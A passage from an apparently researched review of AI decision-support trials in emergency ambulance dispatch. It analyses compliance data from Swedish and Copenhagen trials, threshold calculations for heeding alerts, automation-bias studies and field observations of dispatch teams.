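The evidence that the scores changed staff behaviour is much firmer. In the control arm, where the software calculated the scores but hid them, the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score in 54.0% of situations. That is not far above the 45% to 50% that random choice would produce with about 2.2 patients per situation, so the model and the unaided staff made largely different choices. When the software showed staff which patient had the highest score, agreement was 80.9%.

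The display changed at least 27 decisions in every 100, but the number of correct decisions rose by only about 6. Many of the changes must have either made the decision worse or made no difference because the patients had the same NEWS, so high compliance clearly did not guarantee good decisions here.

Overriding the model did not help on average. If dispatchers had always followed it, 72.2% of decisions would have been correct, or about 26 more of the 660. In the roughly 126 situations where they overrode it, the model was right noticeably more often than they were. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and it again measures correctness only by NEWS. Compared with dispatchers, the model tended to give higher priority to patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and to elderly patients with general complaints. Dispatchers may have had a good reason to put the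 broken hip ahead of a mild fever.

The colour of the mark made no measurable difference to how often dispatchers followed it. They followed 81.7% of the red, high-confidence marks and 80.3% of the orange, low-confidence ones. The red marks were more reliable, since the marked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

Dispatchers who ignored the colours were not necessarily wrong. An orange mark may often have meant that the patients were about equally ill, so that either choice would do, although orange marks were still right more often than unaided dispatchers were overall. Spangler and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every red mark and otherwise decided as they actually did, 71.8% of their choices would have been correct, almost the same as with full compliance. This does not show that dispatchers can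 safely be left to decide the orange cases alone, because they had seen the orange marks and followed four-fifths of them.

Experiments elsewhere have found that people sometimes respond to an AI system's stated confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 healthcare professionals diagnose breast ultrasound images online with an AI system. The participants agreed with the system less and took longer when its stated confidence was low. High confidence increased their trust, but they relied on the system too much and became less accurate. They could check each suggestion against the image, whereas a dispatcher had only notes and colleagues to consult.

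Accurate confidence figures may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain. In another task, participants decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model, so that an event it put at 80% happened about 80% of the time, did not by itself bring decisions closer to the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely once the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. MADLAD's main display showed dispatchers red and orange instead of numbers, and they could easily have taken the colours to mean how ill the patient was.

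The scores also seem to have shortened the decision. The median time from comparison to dispatch for the first patient fell from 202 seconds to 96, a small saving compared with a wait of half an hour. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the intervals around the two medians do not overlap. Dispatchers and nurses may have agreed sooner because they had a recommendation to start from, or the discussion may have become a formality. Spangler and colleagues did not report what was said, so the trial does not show which happened.

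The researchers used nearly four years of data to check whether dispatchers had learned from the model. If they had, their decisions in the control arm should have improved over time, as some feared had happened in Copenhagen. The researchers found no improvement, with a monthly odds ratio for a correct decision of 1.00 (interval 0.98 to 1.01). This rules out rapid learning but not a 1% monthly rise in the odds, which would add up to a fair improvement over the whole trial.

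Compliance may have declined. Its odds changed by a factor of 0.98 a month, but Spangler and colleagues report no evidence of a trend because the P value was .07. If the decline was real and steady, compliance would have fallen over 46 months from the high 80s to the low 70s, in per cent. A centre that adopted such a tool permanently would want to monitor compliance for such a decline.

When the software hid the scores, some dispatchers apparently repeated the comparison to try to see them. The researchers had expected this and programmed the server to put a repeated comparison of the same patients in the same arm, but adding another patient got around the check. Of the 350 comparisons excluded for breaking the protocol, 200 had started in the control arm. The full set of randomised situations was also uneven, with 969 in the intervention arm and 876 in the control arm. Chance alone would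 produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time.

Some repeats may have innocent explanations, such as a new patient joining the queue or the free ambulance leaving for an emergency. Patients in the two arms were similar, and Spangler and colleagues think bias is unlikely. But if dispatchers tried again mainly when they found the choice hard, the exclusions would have removed hard cases from the control arm, and the trial would understate the benefit of the scores.

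### Why follow a ranking but not an alert?

Spangler and colleagues attribute the lack of effect in Copenhagen to non-compliance, and argue that both trials show the need to learn how to build trust in such tools. However, the two trials measured different things, and the contrast between them is weaker than it appears.

Copenhagen's operators recognised nearly all the flagged arrests without help, so the alert could have changed the result in only 9.5% of those calls. It seems to have done so in about a quarter of that 9.5%. In MADLAD, unaided dispatchers disagreed with the model in 46% of situations, and the display reduced that disagreement by nearly three-fifths. If Copenhagen's operators had been as responsive, recognition would have risen by about 5.5 points, an increase the Copenhagen trial was too small to rule out. The recognition figures therefore cannot show that the operators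 there were less willing to take advice than MADLAD's dispatchers, though the timing data suggest they were.

If the difference is real, it could have several causes, and neither trial can separate them because the tools, tasks and staff all differed between the two.

One possible explanation is that following the advice took more resources in Copenhagen. In MADLAD, the dispatcher had to choose a patient anyway and would send one ambulance whichever patient they chose. Following a Copenhagen alert meant sending two vehicles, usually for a false alarm. The extra demand was smaller than that suggests, though, because Blomberg and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts received a full cardiac arrest response anyway.

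The Swedish dispatchers also asked for the advice, by pressing a button when they were making the decision, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared while the operator was questioning a caller. They also chose which situations to compare. During the trial, 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than half an hour, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients into comparisons. They may have left out situations where they already knew which patient to prioritise, which would raise compliance in the rest. According to the registry entry, staff were "encouraged but not required to comply".

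The operator's own knowledge could also matter. In Copenhagen, the person who received the alert was talking to the caller and could ask whether the patient was breathing. The Swedish dispatcher had to rely on the nurses' notes, which the model also used, and on the nurses themselves. Nizri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. This was partly because people also needed knowledge that could make up for the model's errors. That might explain why a dispatcher with little separate information would defer to a score, though the nurses could supply some.

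False alarms are the most familiar explanation. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, review research in which frequent false alarms made people trust alarms less, react more slowly and respond less often. But their own experiment shows that people can also underuse accurate cues. Eighty students sorted products into intact and faulty with the help of red and green cues. They followed one version of the cues too little, even though it was right 90% of the time, more often than they were on their own. They relied on it more when they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

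Swedish dispatchers probably got little feedback of that kind, yet they followed the model most of the time. Perhaps its mistakes were harder to notice. A Copenhagen operator could learn within seconds that an alert was false, because the caller said the patient was sitting up and talking. A Swedish dispatcher who sent the first ambulance to the less ill of two patients would often never find out. Dispatchers would then have had little reason to lose trust in the model, whether or not it was accurate. This would also fit their response to the colours, since dispatchers who seldom learned which patient had been sicker could not have discovered that red marks were right more often than orange ones.

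## When ignoring an alert is reasonable: a calculation

Four in five of the alerts in the Copenhagen trial were false, yet Blomberg and colleagues treated non-compliance as the problem to fix. Whether an operator should heed an alert depends on how likely it is to be true and how the harm of missing a cardiac arrest compares with the harm of a needless response. The trial's figures support a good case for heeding the average alert, but a much weaker one for heeding alerts that operators would not otherwise have acted on, which are the only ones where compliance changes what the operator does.

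### From an alert to a probability

In Copenhagen, 0.66% of the calls the model processed were confirmed arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, and its specificity of 97.4% meant that it flagged 2.6% of the other calls by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these numbers:

P(arrest, given an alert) = (0.0066 × 0.850) / (0.0066 × 0.850 + 0.9934 × 0.026) ≈ 0.18

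An alert therefore raises the probability of an arrest 27-fold, from 0.66% to about 18%.

That is the right estimate for someone who knows only that the model flagged the call. But the average alert appeared 83 seconds into the call, when the operator had already heard a good deal. By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the operator's prior odds of a cardiac arrest by 0.850/0.026, or about 33. If the patient is sitting up and complaining, and the operator puts the chance of an arrest at 1 in 10,000, the alert raises it to about 1 in 300. If an elderly man has reportedly collapsed and won't answer, and the operator puts the chance at 5%, the same alert raises it to 63%.

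Even these revisions are probably too large. Multiplying by 33 is correct only if the alert is independent of what the operator has already taken into account, but the model classifies a transcript of the same conversation. If the caller's remark that "he's not breathing right" both made the operator suspicious and triggered the alert, an operator who multiplies by 33 counts that remark twice. The alert came without an explanation, so operators could not tell how much it added to what they already knew.

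### The threshold for acting

Let B be the benefit of responding to a real arrest that would otherwise go unrecognised, and C the cost of responding when there is no arrest. If the probability of an arrest is p, heeding the alert gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. Heeding is better when the gain is larger, which happens when

p > C / (B + C).

Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the expected outcomes of treating and not treating, and adds that the threshold depends on how the decision-maker weighs benefits and harms. Two operators who agree about the probability can therefore choose different responses without either having made a mistake.

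If 17.8% of alerts are correct, heeding an alert is better than ignoring it when the benefit of heeding a correct alert (B) is more than about 4.6 times the loss from heeding a false one (C). Few people would dispute that B is that much larger for cardiac arrest, where B is a chance of saving a life and C is usually a wasted journey. An operator with no other information should therefore heed the alert.

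Operators can also ask another question before deciding whether to act on an alert. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first between them. In an emergency call, the test is a question about breathing that takes a few seconds. The Copenhagen protocol told operators who heeded an alert to dispatch immediately, which makes sense only above the upper threshold. For many alerts at around 18%, checking first was probably the better choice.

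### Alerts that would change the response

The 17.8% figure covers all alerts, including those where operators reached the same conclusion on their own. Operators recognised most of the flagged arrests, and sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. In all these calls, acting on the alert would have changed little except perhaps the timing.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that operators who heeded every alert would have recognised 54 more arrests, but would also have sent a full response to 1,519 more calls where there was no arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest found. Only about 3.4% of the alerts that would have changed the response were true, so heeding them is justified only if B is more than 28 times C.

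The two counts come from slightly different sets of calls. The 54 missed arrests are among the 654 arrests left after all the exclusions, whereas the 1,519 false alerts include every one in the 5,242 randomised calls. The main analysis left out about 305 true alerts, including repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR. If operators had missed arrests at the same rate in those calls, there would be about 79 missed arrests and the ratio would fall to 19. But many of those patients were already getting help, so finding their arrests would have been less useful.

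The figure of 1,519 may also overstate the number of extra ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues count an additional ambulance with lights and sirens for each of these patients, but some may already have been sent one without the physician-staffed vehicle. The benefit can also be overstated, because an operator who fails to recognise an arrest may still send an ambulance at top priority, in which case the alert would add only the CPR instructions and the physician.

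Twenty-eight needless responses for each arrest may still be justified. Suppose that recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points (a figure chosen only for illustration). The 54 arrests would then mean 2.7 extra survivors, or one for every 560 needless responses. Over the 16 months of the trial, the 1,519 needless responses average about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people. If the region had vehicles to spare, that seems justified.

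### When ambulances are short

The answer changes when there are no spare vehicles, because C then includes the harm to the next patient. On the same assumption about survival, acting on these alerts saves lives on balance only if fewer than one in 560 needless responses causes a death.

Suppose that one needless response in 200 delays an ambulance for another critically ill patient, and that the delay lowers that patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. That is one death for every 2,000 needless responses, so operators should heed the alerts. If a busy night raises the share to one in 50, with the same model and the same callers, there is one death for every 500, and heeding the alerts causes slightly more deaths than it prevents.

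*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, raises a similar concern about shortages. It recommends stricter adherence to the existing dispatch protocol but advises against adding more terms to it, because the extra false positives would harm the ambulance service's overall performance.

Operators may lack the information to judge C. In Copenhagen, the nurse or paramedic on the call does not send the vehicle and may not know how many are free. One solution would be to raise the model's alert threshold when few ambulances are available. Another is to decide on each part of the response separately. Neither asking again about breathing nor starting CPR instructions uses an ambulance, so an operator could reasonably do either at a probability too low to justify sending two vehicles.

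### How supervision moves the threshold

So far B and C have been harms and benefits to patients. Operators also have to think about what a supervisor will say. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for making a mistake by going against an algorithm's recommendation, for example because the mistake triggers an audit or a backlash.

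If an operator expects a penalty M for ignoring an alert that proves true, the threshold falls to C/(B + C + M). McLaughlin and Spiess also include a penalty for acting when the algorithm advised against it. A centre might penalise every needless dispatch, with or without an alert. If that penalty is D, the threshold without M rises to (C + D)/(B + C + D).

The table takes a case where B is ten times C.

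| What the operator expects from supervisors | Threshold | Average alert (17.8%) | Alert the operator would otherwise not act on (3.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.1% | Heed | Ignore |
| Penalty of 20C for ignoring a true alert | 3.2% | Heed | Heed |
| Penalty of 2C for a needless dispatch | 23.1% | Ignore | Ignore |

Only the operator with no penalty makes the best choice for patients in both columns. The penalty for ignored alerts would lead operators to send ambulances that, on these numbers, do more harm than good. A manager who measured only compliance would count this as an improvement, because compliance would rise.

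McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that when people defer to a recommendation to protect themselves, they make less use of information the algorithm lacks. In an emergency call, that might be a gasp in the background or the fact that the patient has just spoken. They propose issuing the recommendation less often as the penalty for ignoring it grows, and withholding it when the algorithm is unsure. A centre that disciplines staff for ignoring true alerts should therefore show fewer alerts.

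The model is theoretical, but there is field evidence from tennis that review can shift people's thresholds. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Under review, officials called more close balls "in". Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls on balls just inside it fell by 4.1 points. Overturning an "out" call is the more awkward correction, because the umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it.

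Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches came from before its adoption. But officials also shifted their close calls within matches, away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, which makes it more likely that the review changed their calls. A call centre that investigates every missed cardiac arrest and never mentions needless dispatches would create a similar incentive, even without a written penalty.

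### Automation bias and false alarms

The calculation describes what a careful operator should do. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades how people actually work with machines. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because the people who set the alarm did not consider how rare the condition it was meant to detect was.

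With a specificity of 97.4%, fewer than half of the Copenhagen model's alerts were true. For half to be true at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be about 99.4%. Designers often accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real events, a policy that Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach.

Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. They may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed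 it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that their instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

The students underestimated how many events the aid announced, putting it at 81% when it was 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 events in 100 with the aid, compared with 84 without it. So an aid can reduce the total number of errors while causing some new ones, and people can follow it without trusting it very much.

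Students in a laboratory, however, have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find automation bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This is some reason to expect less automation bias from experienced operators.

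### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The absence of an alert is also informative. In Copenhagen, it should have lowered the probability of a cardiac arrest from 0.66% to about 0.10%. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the absence of one "reliance". Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct.

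People do not judge an alarm's alerts and its silences separately. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One version of the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Its silence was always correct, yet students who used it steered worse during the silent periods than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They also detected failures less well than students with no alarm at all. Students whose alarm missed many failures were less willing to trust its silence but still acted when it sounded.

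The students with the false alarms still acted on 93% of the true alarms, but on only 35% of the false ones, so they were using the gauge to tell the two apart. Copenhagen's operators may have checked alerts in much the same way, by questioning the caller.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry using coloured cues, red for a threat and green for no threat. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Participants used the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but ignored them when only 75% were.

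False alarms may have a useful side effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which drivers who ignored an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard. But the evidence on drivers is inconsistent. Some studies found that compliance fell as false alarms increased, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In the article's own second experiment, participants ignored reliable and unreliable cues alike.

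Distrusting a tool does not always protect people from error when it raises no alert, either. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, draw on a study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The software increased some readers' errors on some cases, and could do so even when readers said they mistrusted it. One possible explanation is that a reader who would normally recall a patient over a doubtful feature waits to see whether the software marks it, and does not recall the patient if no mark appears. The researchers argue that "complacency" is a poor name for this, since the reader may still be examining the image carefully but now demands stronger evidence before recalling a patient.

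### Time pressure

Emergency calls leave little time to check a suggestion. Experiments have found that people under pressure sometimes rely on automation more and sometimes less, although the usual theory is that they rely on it more to save effort.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a DNA test. Nineteen of these 38 cases came with the countdown.

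The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share among wrong suggestions must be higher. The countdown did raise the weight experts gave the AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = .017), where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it. When experts switched to a wrong answer, they were off by 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. On average, the AI still made experts' estimates more accurate.

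The timing of the advice may matter as much as the total time available. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI suggestions if they had little time to look at the case first, and followed them less blindly if they had enough time to decide afterwards. The average Copenhagen alert came late enough for operators to have formed their own view.

### Predictions for emergency calls

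This suggests that earlier alerts would have more influence on how operators interpret callers. An operator who sees "Suspect cardiac arrest" after 20 seconds may take "he's breathing a bit" to mean gasping, when without the alert it might have sounded reassuring. That would help if the patient were in cardiac arrest, but after a false alert the operator might keep looking for an arrest and miss the stroke or overdose the caller was describing.

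Neither randomised trial of AI in dispatch tested this, because neither varied the timing of the advice, the rate of false alarms or the penalties for ignoring advice. Copenhagen's result could therefore mean either that operators had learned to disregard the tool after false alarms or that they were sensibly checking each alert. A trial that randomly assigned operators to a stricter or looser alert threshold for several months could distinguish these explanations. If operators had learned to disregard the tool, those who had seen more false alarms would respond more slowly to equally convincing alerts.

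It is also unknown how operators respond when the tool gives no alert. In theory, frequent false alarms should stop them from trusting the absence of an alert, but breast-screening research suggests that it may still make them demand stronger evidence. The Copenhagen trial randomised only flagged calls, so it could not show whether operators became less alert on the rest. Reduced alertness would probably have led to few additional missed arrests there, because operators in 2014 had recognised very few of the arrests that the model missed. The Swedish model tested on calls from 2018 missed more of the arrests that operators found, so a centre using such a model would have more reason to check what its operators do when no alert appears.

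## Field studies of how operators use decision support

Neither trial reported what operators said to callers or colleagues after the software advised them. Field studies come closer to showing this because researchers watch operators at work, interview them or analyse their recorded choices. Most of the studies so far describe centres without AI, so they show the work that a tool would be added to, but not the effect it would have.

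### Choosing a vehicle

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) analyses how ambulance dispatchers worked with a system that automatically assigns ambulances to medical emergencies based on the characteristics of each event. Centres introduce such systems largely to help with complicated situations, but dispatchers used this one less when events were more complex and more often chose vehicles by hand.

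The study is about assigning vehicles, so it doesn't show that operators would also set aside a model's interpretation of what a caller means. An assignment system uses facts about the event that someone has already recorded, whereas an alert like Copenhagen's depends on a conversation that is still going on.

The researchers conclude that transparency and trust are critical when a centre introduces such a tool. They may be right, but lower use in complex events does not by itself show distrust. A dispatcher may have good reason to choose by hand, such as knowing that a road is blocked or that a crew is about to come free. In a simple event, the dispatcher would often have picked the same ambulance as the system, so accepting its choice makes no difference. Finding out whether dispatchers were rejecting good advice would require knowing how good the system's choices were at each level of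 complexity. In the Swedish trial, which allowed such a comparison, overriding the model did not help on average.

The pattern also makes overall usage figures misleading. Suppose nine in ten events are simple, and dispatchers use the system in 90% of the simple events but only 30% of the complex ones. Overall use is then 84%, which looks like wide acceptance, even though dispatchers usually don't use the system in the complex events it was meant for.

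Some advocates would deliberately leave routine work to software. The European Emergency Number Association's *From manual routines to life-saving automation* recommends automated dispatch as the first choice for all life-threatening cases, and wherever possible for other urgent ones, so that dispatchers can concentrate on the unexpected. This divides cases by urgency, but some urgent cases, such as a motorway crash with several casualties, are also complicated.

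### Two people and 2,000 calls

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed observation. It describes a small team in Wales that sends doctors and critical care practitioners to the sickest patients by helicopter or fast car. Three of the five authors work for the service. The team was not using AI, and the purpose of the study was to decide whether and where to introduce it.

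The team's base, the critical care hub, is inside the Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre. A critical care clinician and an allocator, who helps coordinate the teams, work each 12-hour shift. They watch a list of every emergency medical call in Wales, nearly 2,000 a day, and send a team to about 15 of them. The ambulance service handles every call as usual, so the hub decides only whether a patient should also get specialist help.

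A researcher spent more than 50 hours in the hub learning how it worked, including five shift handovers, and about 50 more in meetings and discussions with staff. Structured observation took another 22 hours. The researcher used the first five to develop a coding scheme and the other 17, over two day shifts and two night shifts, to record each interaction on paper. To comply with the ethical approval, the researcher sat where the screens were unreadable. The counts therefore show who spoke to whom and why, but not what the speakers were looking at.

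Wilson and colleagues identify three main decisions on the way to sending a team:

1. Whether to view a call. Each call takes up one line on the list, with the time, place, patient's approximate age, a code from the call-taker's protocol and a few words of free text. Clicking on it opens the call-taker's notes.
2. Whether to interrogate it, meaning to seek information directly from the scene. Hub staff can listen to the call while it is in progress and type questions for the call-taker to ask. They can also take the call over once the call-taker has finished, or ring a relative or an ambulance crew.
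3. Whether to dispatch a team. This depends on the patient and on which teams could get there in time. In a few cases staff skip the interrogation and dispatch at once.

Staff open more than half of all calls, which is over 1,000 a day, or roughly one every 90 seconds. Fewer than 2% of calls reach the third decision with information from the scene. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and up to 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Calls also change position as call-takers update them. When both members of the team are on the phone or coordinating crews, nobody watches the list for periods of a few minutes to over half an hour. They then have to work out what has changed.

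They keep up largely by talking. The researcher recorded about 31 interactions an hour, or one every two minutes.

| Purpose of the interaction | Average per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updates between the pair on the overall situation, such as which team will soon be free | 13.6 | 44% |
| Communication with crews, hospitals and other people outside the pair | 8.4 | 27% |
| Exchanges between the pair about a particular call | 3.4 | 11% |
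| Short confirmations and help with shared tasks | 3.0 | 10% |
| Matters unrelated to the task, such as breaks or staffing news | 1.2 | 4% |
| Professional advice from one to the other | 1.1 | 4% |

These figures count interactions, not their duration. Communication with people outside the pair made up only about a quarter of the interactions but took up most of the interaction time. Updates within the pair were often only a few words long.

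Colleagues gave most of these updates without being asked. On average, a pair gave each other about ten updates an hour on the overall situation and asked for about three. The balance varied widely between pairs. In the busiest hour of one shift, one pair offered 20 updates unprompted and asked for two. In the busiest hour of another shift, a different pair offered four and asked for 11, although the same experienced allocator was on duty both times. Two hours are too few to explain the difference, but they suggest that a tool that suits one pair may interrupt another.

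Being in the same room helped the pair coordinate, because one colleague could point at a screen, or hear half of the other's phone call and join in. On the observed night shifts, they worked from different places and muted their shared line during outside calls, so they had to report to each other afterwards. They had about 22 interactions an hour at night, compared with 39 by day. Distance may explain only part of this difference, since fewer calls come in at night and only one of the service's four aircraft can fly then.

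### Why start with the list?

Wilson and colleagues argue that AI should help with the first decision, whether to view a call. They plan to add a simple score to the existing list and test how it affects staff.

Their case is partly practical. Everything the staff use for the first decision is text in one computer system, and the supplier already provides a way to add information to the list. Later decisions draw on live audio, video from the scene, the weather, and facts that staff remember or have on paper, such as which team started the day with an equipment problem. Someone would have to type all that in whenever it changed.

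Mistakes also waste less time at the first step. If the score wrongly picks out a call, someone opens it, reads a few lines and closes it. A wrong suggestion to question a caller could tie up a clinician on the phone. Staff could also review a few of the score's mistakes each shift, but reviewing its mistakes at the later steps would take much longer.

The deciding factor was that staff did not want software to suggest dispatches, partly because they would have to check what information it had picked up and from where. If they doubted a colleague's judgement, they could ask why and get an answer in a few words, but they expected software to give long explanations that would be hard to question. They also doubted that it could ask the right follow-up questions. For example, on a call about a choking child, a clinician who hears a baby crying in the background will ask whether that is the patient.

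None of this shows that a score would help. The staff had strong views about where they would accept AI, but they were judging a tool they had only imagined. A short, well-placed explanation might have changed their minds about using AI for the later decisions, and a poor score might change their minds about using it for the first.

The hub has already tried a simpler aid, which let call-takers flag calls they thought would interest it. They flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, and the hub eventually had the feature removed. The aid didn't use AI, but a model would face the same difficulty because so few calls are suitable. If 15 calls a day were suitable and a model flagged 80% of those and 5% of the rest, staff would see 12 correct flags and about 99 false ones.

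Whether such a flag saves work depends on what staff do with the other calls. If they opened only the flagged ones, they would open about 111 a day instead of more than 1,000, but would miss three suitable patients. If they kept checking the rest of the list to avoid this, the flags would add to their work. An advantage of a score is that staff can work further down the ranking on a quiet day and stop sooner on a busy one. Wilson and colleagues found that staff already vary their threshold in this way.

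Mistakes are hardest to discover in the first decision, when staff choose which calls to open. If a heavy animal knocks someone down and crushes them, the call may be listed as a fall from a low height because the caller mentioned the fall first and the call-taker chose the protocol for falls. A model that relied on that code could give the call a low score. If staff trusted the score and didn't open the call, they would have no reason to suspect an error unless an ambulance crew later asked for help.

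Past records are a poor guide to what the model should have recommended. They show whether a team gave critical care at the scene, but patients who died before the team could act count as having received none, as do patients whom the team sensibly accompanied to hospital without having to intervene. Patients who needed a team and never got one are hard to find. Wilson and colleagues therefore regard staff judgement as the best available standard. A model that met this standard could reproduce what careful staff would do if they had time to read every line, but its agreement with staff would not show that it could find patients whom even careful staff overlook.

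### Asking a colleague

Unlike the Welsh pair, who can always consult each other, many operators have colleagues in the room but no time to ask them. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 nurses and two paramedics who worked as operators in Oslo. The operators' centre takes more than 260,000 emergency calls a year, and Norwegian rules require such centres to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds.

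The target measures only how long callers wait, but the operators said it also affects the calls themselves. When other callers were waiting, they felt they had to finish the call sooner. They asked about present symptoms and left out medical history and medication, which most of them considered important when they suspected a stroke. They could seldom consult a colleague or the on-call emergency physician when in doubt. One said that operators very often have to decide alone "because everyone is busy".

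The interviews can't show how many strokes this caused operators to miss. An earlier study of the same centre found that operators identified 77% of strokes, and that 16% of the patients they suspected of having a stroke had one. When operators missed a stroke, the median assessment lasted 55 seconds. Jamtli and colleagues take this as a sign that hurried calls are risky. The calls could also have been short because the caller described something ordinary, such as dizziness, and the operator saw no reason to ask more.

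The 16% is close to the share of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts that were correct, so an AI tool with that many false alarms would not be unusual by the standards of human triage. Operators may still be more annoyed by false alarms they did not raise themselves.

Jamtli and colleagues recommend developing AI to help with less obvious strokes, which the operators found hard to tell apart from infections, dementia and the after-effects of earlier strokes. But a model that analyses the call will not get information about the patient's medication if the operator has no time to ask. If it prompts the operator to ask, the call gets longer and the next caller waits. A tool that retrieved the patient's medical history without the operator having to ask might help more. With a tool that analyses calls, a centre should expect operators to respond less to prompts when the queue is long, and could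 check this by comparing their responses with the number of callers waiting.

The evidence that more consultation improves triage is mixed. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* found that Swedish operators working alone agreed with the ambulance crew's assessment more often than operators who had a nurse's support. Those working alone were also less likely to undertriage and better at identifying the most urgent cases. Operators with a nurse's support were better at ruling out the highest urgency level for patients who did not need it.

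Operators choose when to request a nurse and probably do so on harder calls, so this result does not show that the nurses made triage worse. The researchers did not know what symptoms the callers had reported, though the five most common conditions were similar in both groups. A fair test would offer a nurse at random on calls where the operator wanted one. The same selection problem affects any study that compares calls where operators consulted an AI tool with calls where they did not.

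### When guidance becomes an order

The Oslo operators use the Norwegian Index, a set of symptom cards that list the appropriate response for each sign. It is meant to support professional judgement, but many operators said they followed it strictly. If a patient met a criterion, these operators sent an ambulance even when they thought the patient didn't need one.

They gave two reasons: their training had taught them to treat the Index as a procedure, and following it protected them if someone complained. One operator called it a "lifeline". Another recalled a supervisor saying that "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance". Operators and managers seldom raised overtriage as a problem, so the penalty was one-sided, as in the threshold calculation.

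In Copenhagen, by contrast, most of the operators interviewed trusted their own experience more than the similar Danish Index. Both studies rely on a small number of interviews, and operators may not act as they say they do. Still, the difference suggests that a centre can make advice effectively mandatory without changing the software. An optional AI alert could also become effectively mandatory if operators expect ignored alerts to count against them.

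Swedish ambulance nurses have described a similar experience. In *Navigating Clinical Decision Support Systems in Emergency Medical Services*, Puaca, Nord and colleagues (2025) observed four simulated patient visits of about 20 minutes each, in which nurses used an AI tool that estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then interviewed the nurses in two groups. These nurses treat patients in person and do not answer emergency calls. The tool also worked badly enough that one nurse found it hard to evaluate. The nurses' remarks about the systems they already use are more informative than their remarks about the tool.

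One nurse described patients who did not seem to need the emergency department after a full examination, although the system's instruction was to send them there. The employer allowed no exceptions, so nurses who left a patient at home did so at their own risk. The nurse objected that "the little line of text" decided the matter even after all that work. The complaint was partly about the software but mainly about how the employer had chosen to use it.

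The sepsis tool raised other problems. One nurse was puzzled by a message that combined a high risk of sepsis with a low statistical probability. Another worried that a sepsis warning could make a colleague focus on sepsis and miss heart failure. In the simulations, the nurses looked often at the tablet and seldom at the patient. Reading a message could similarly distract an operator on the phone from listening.

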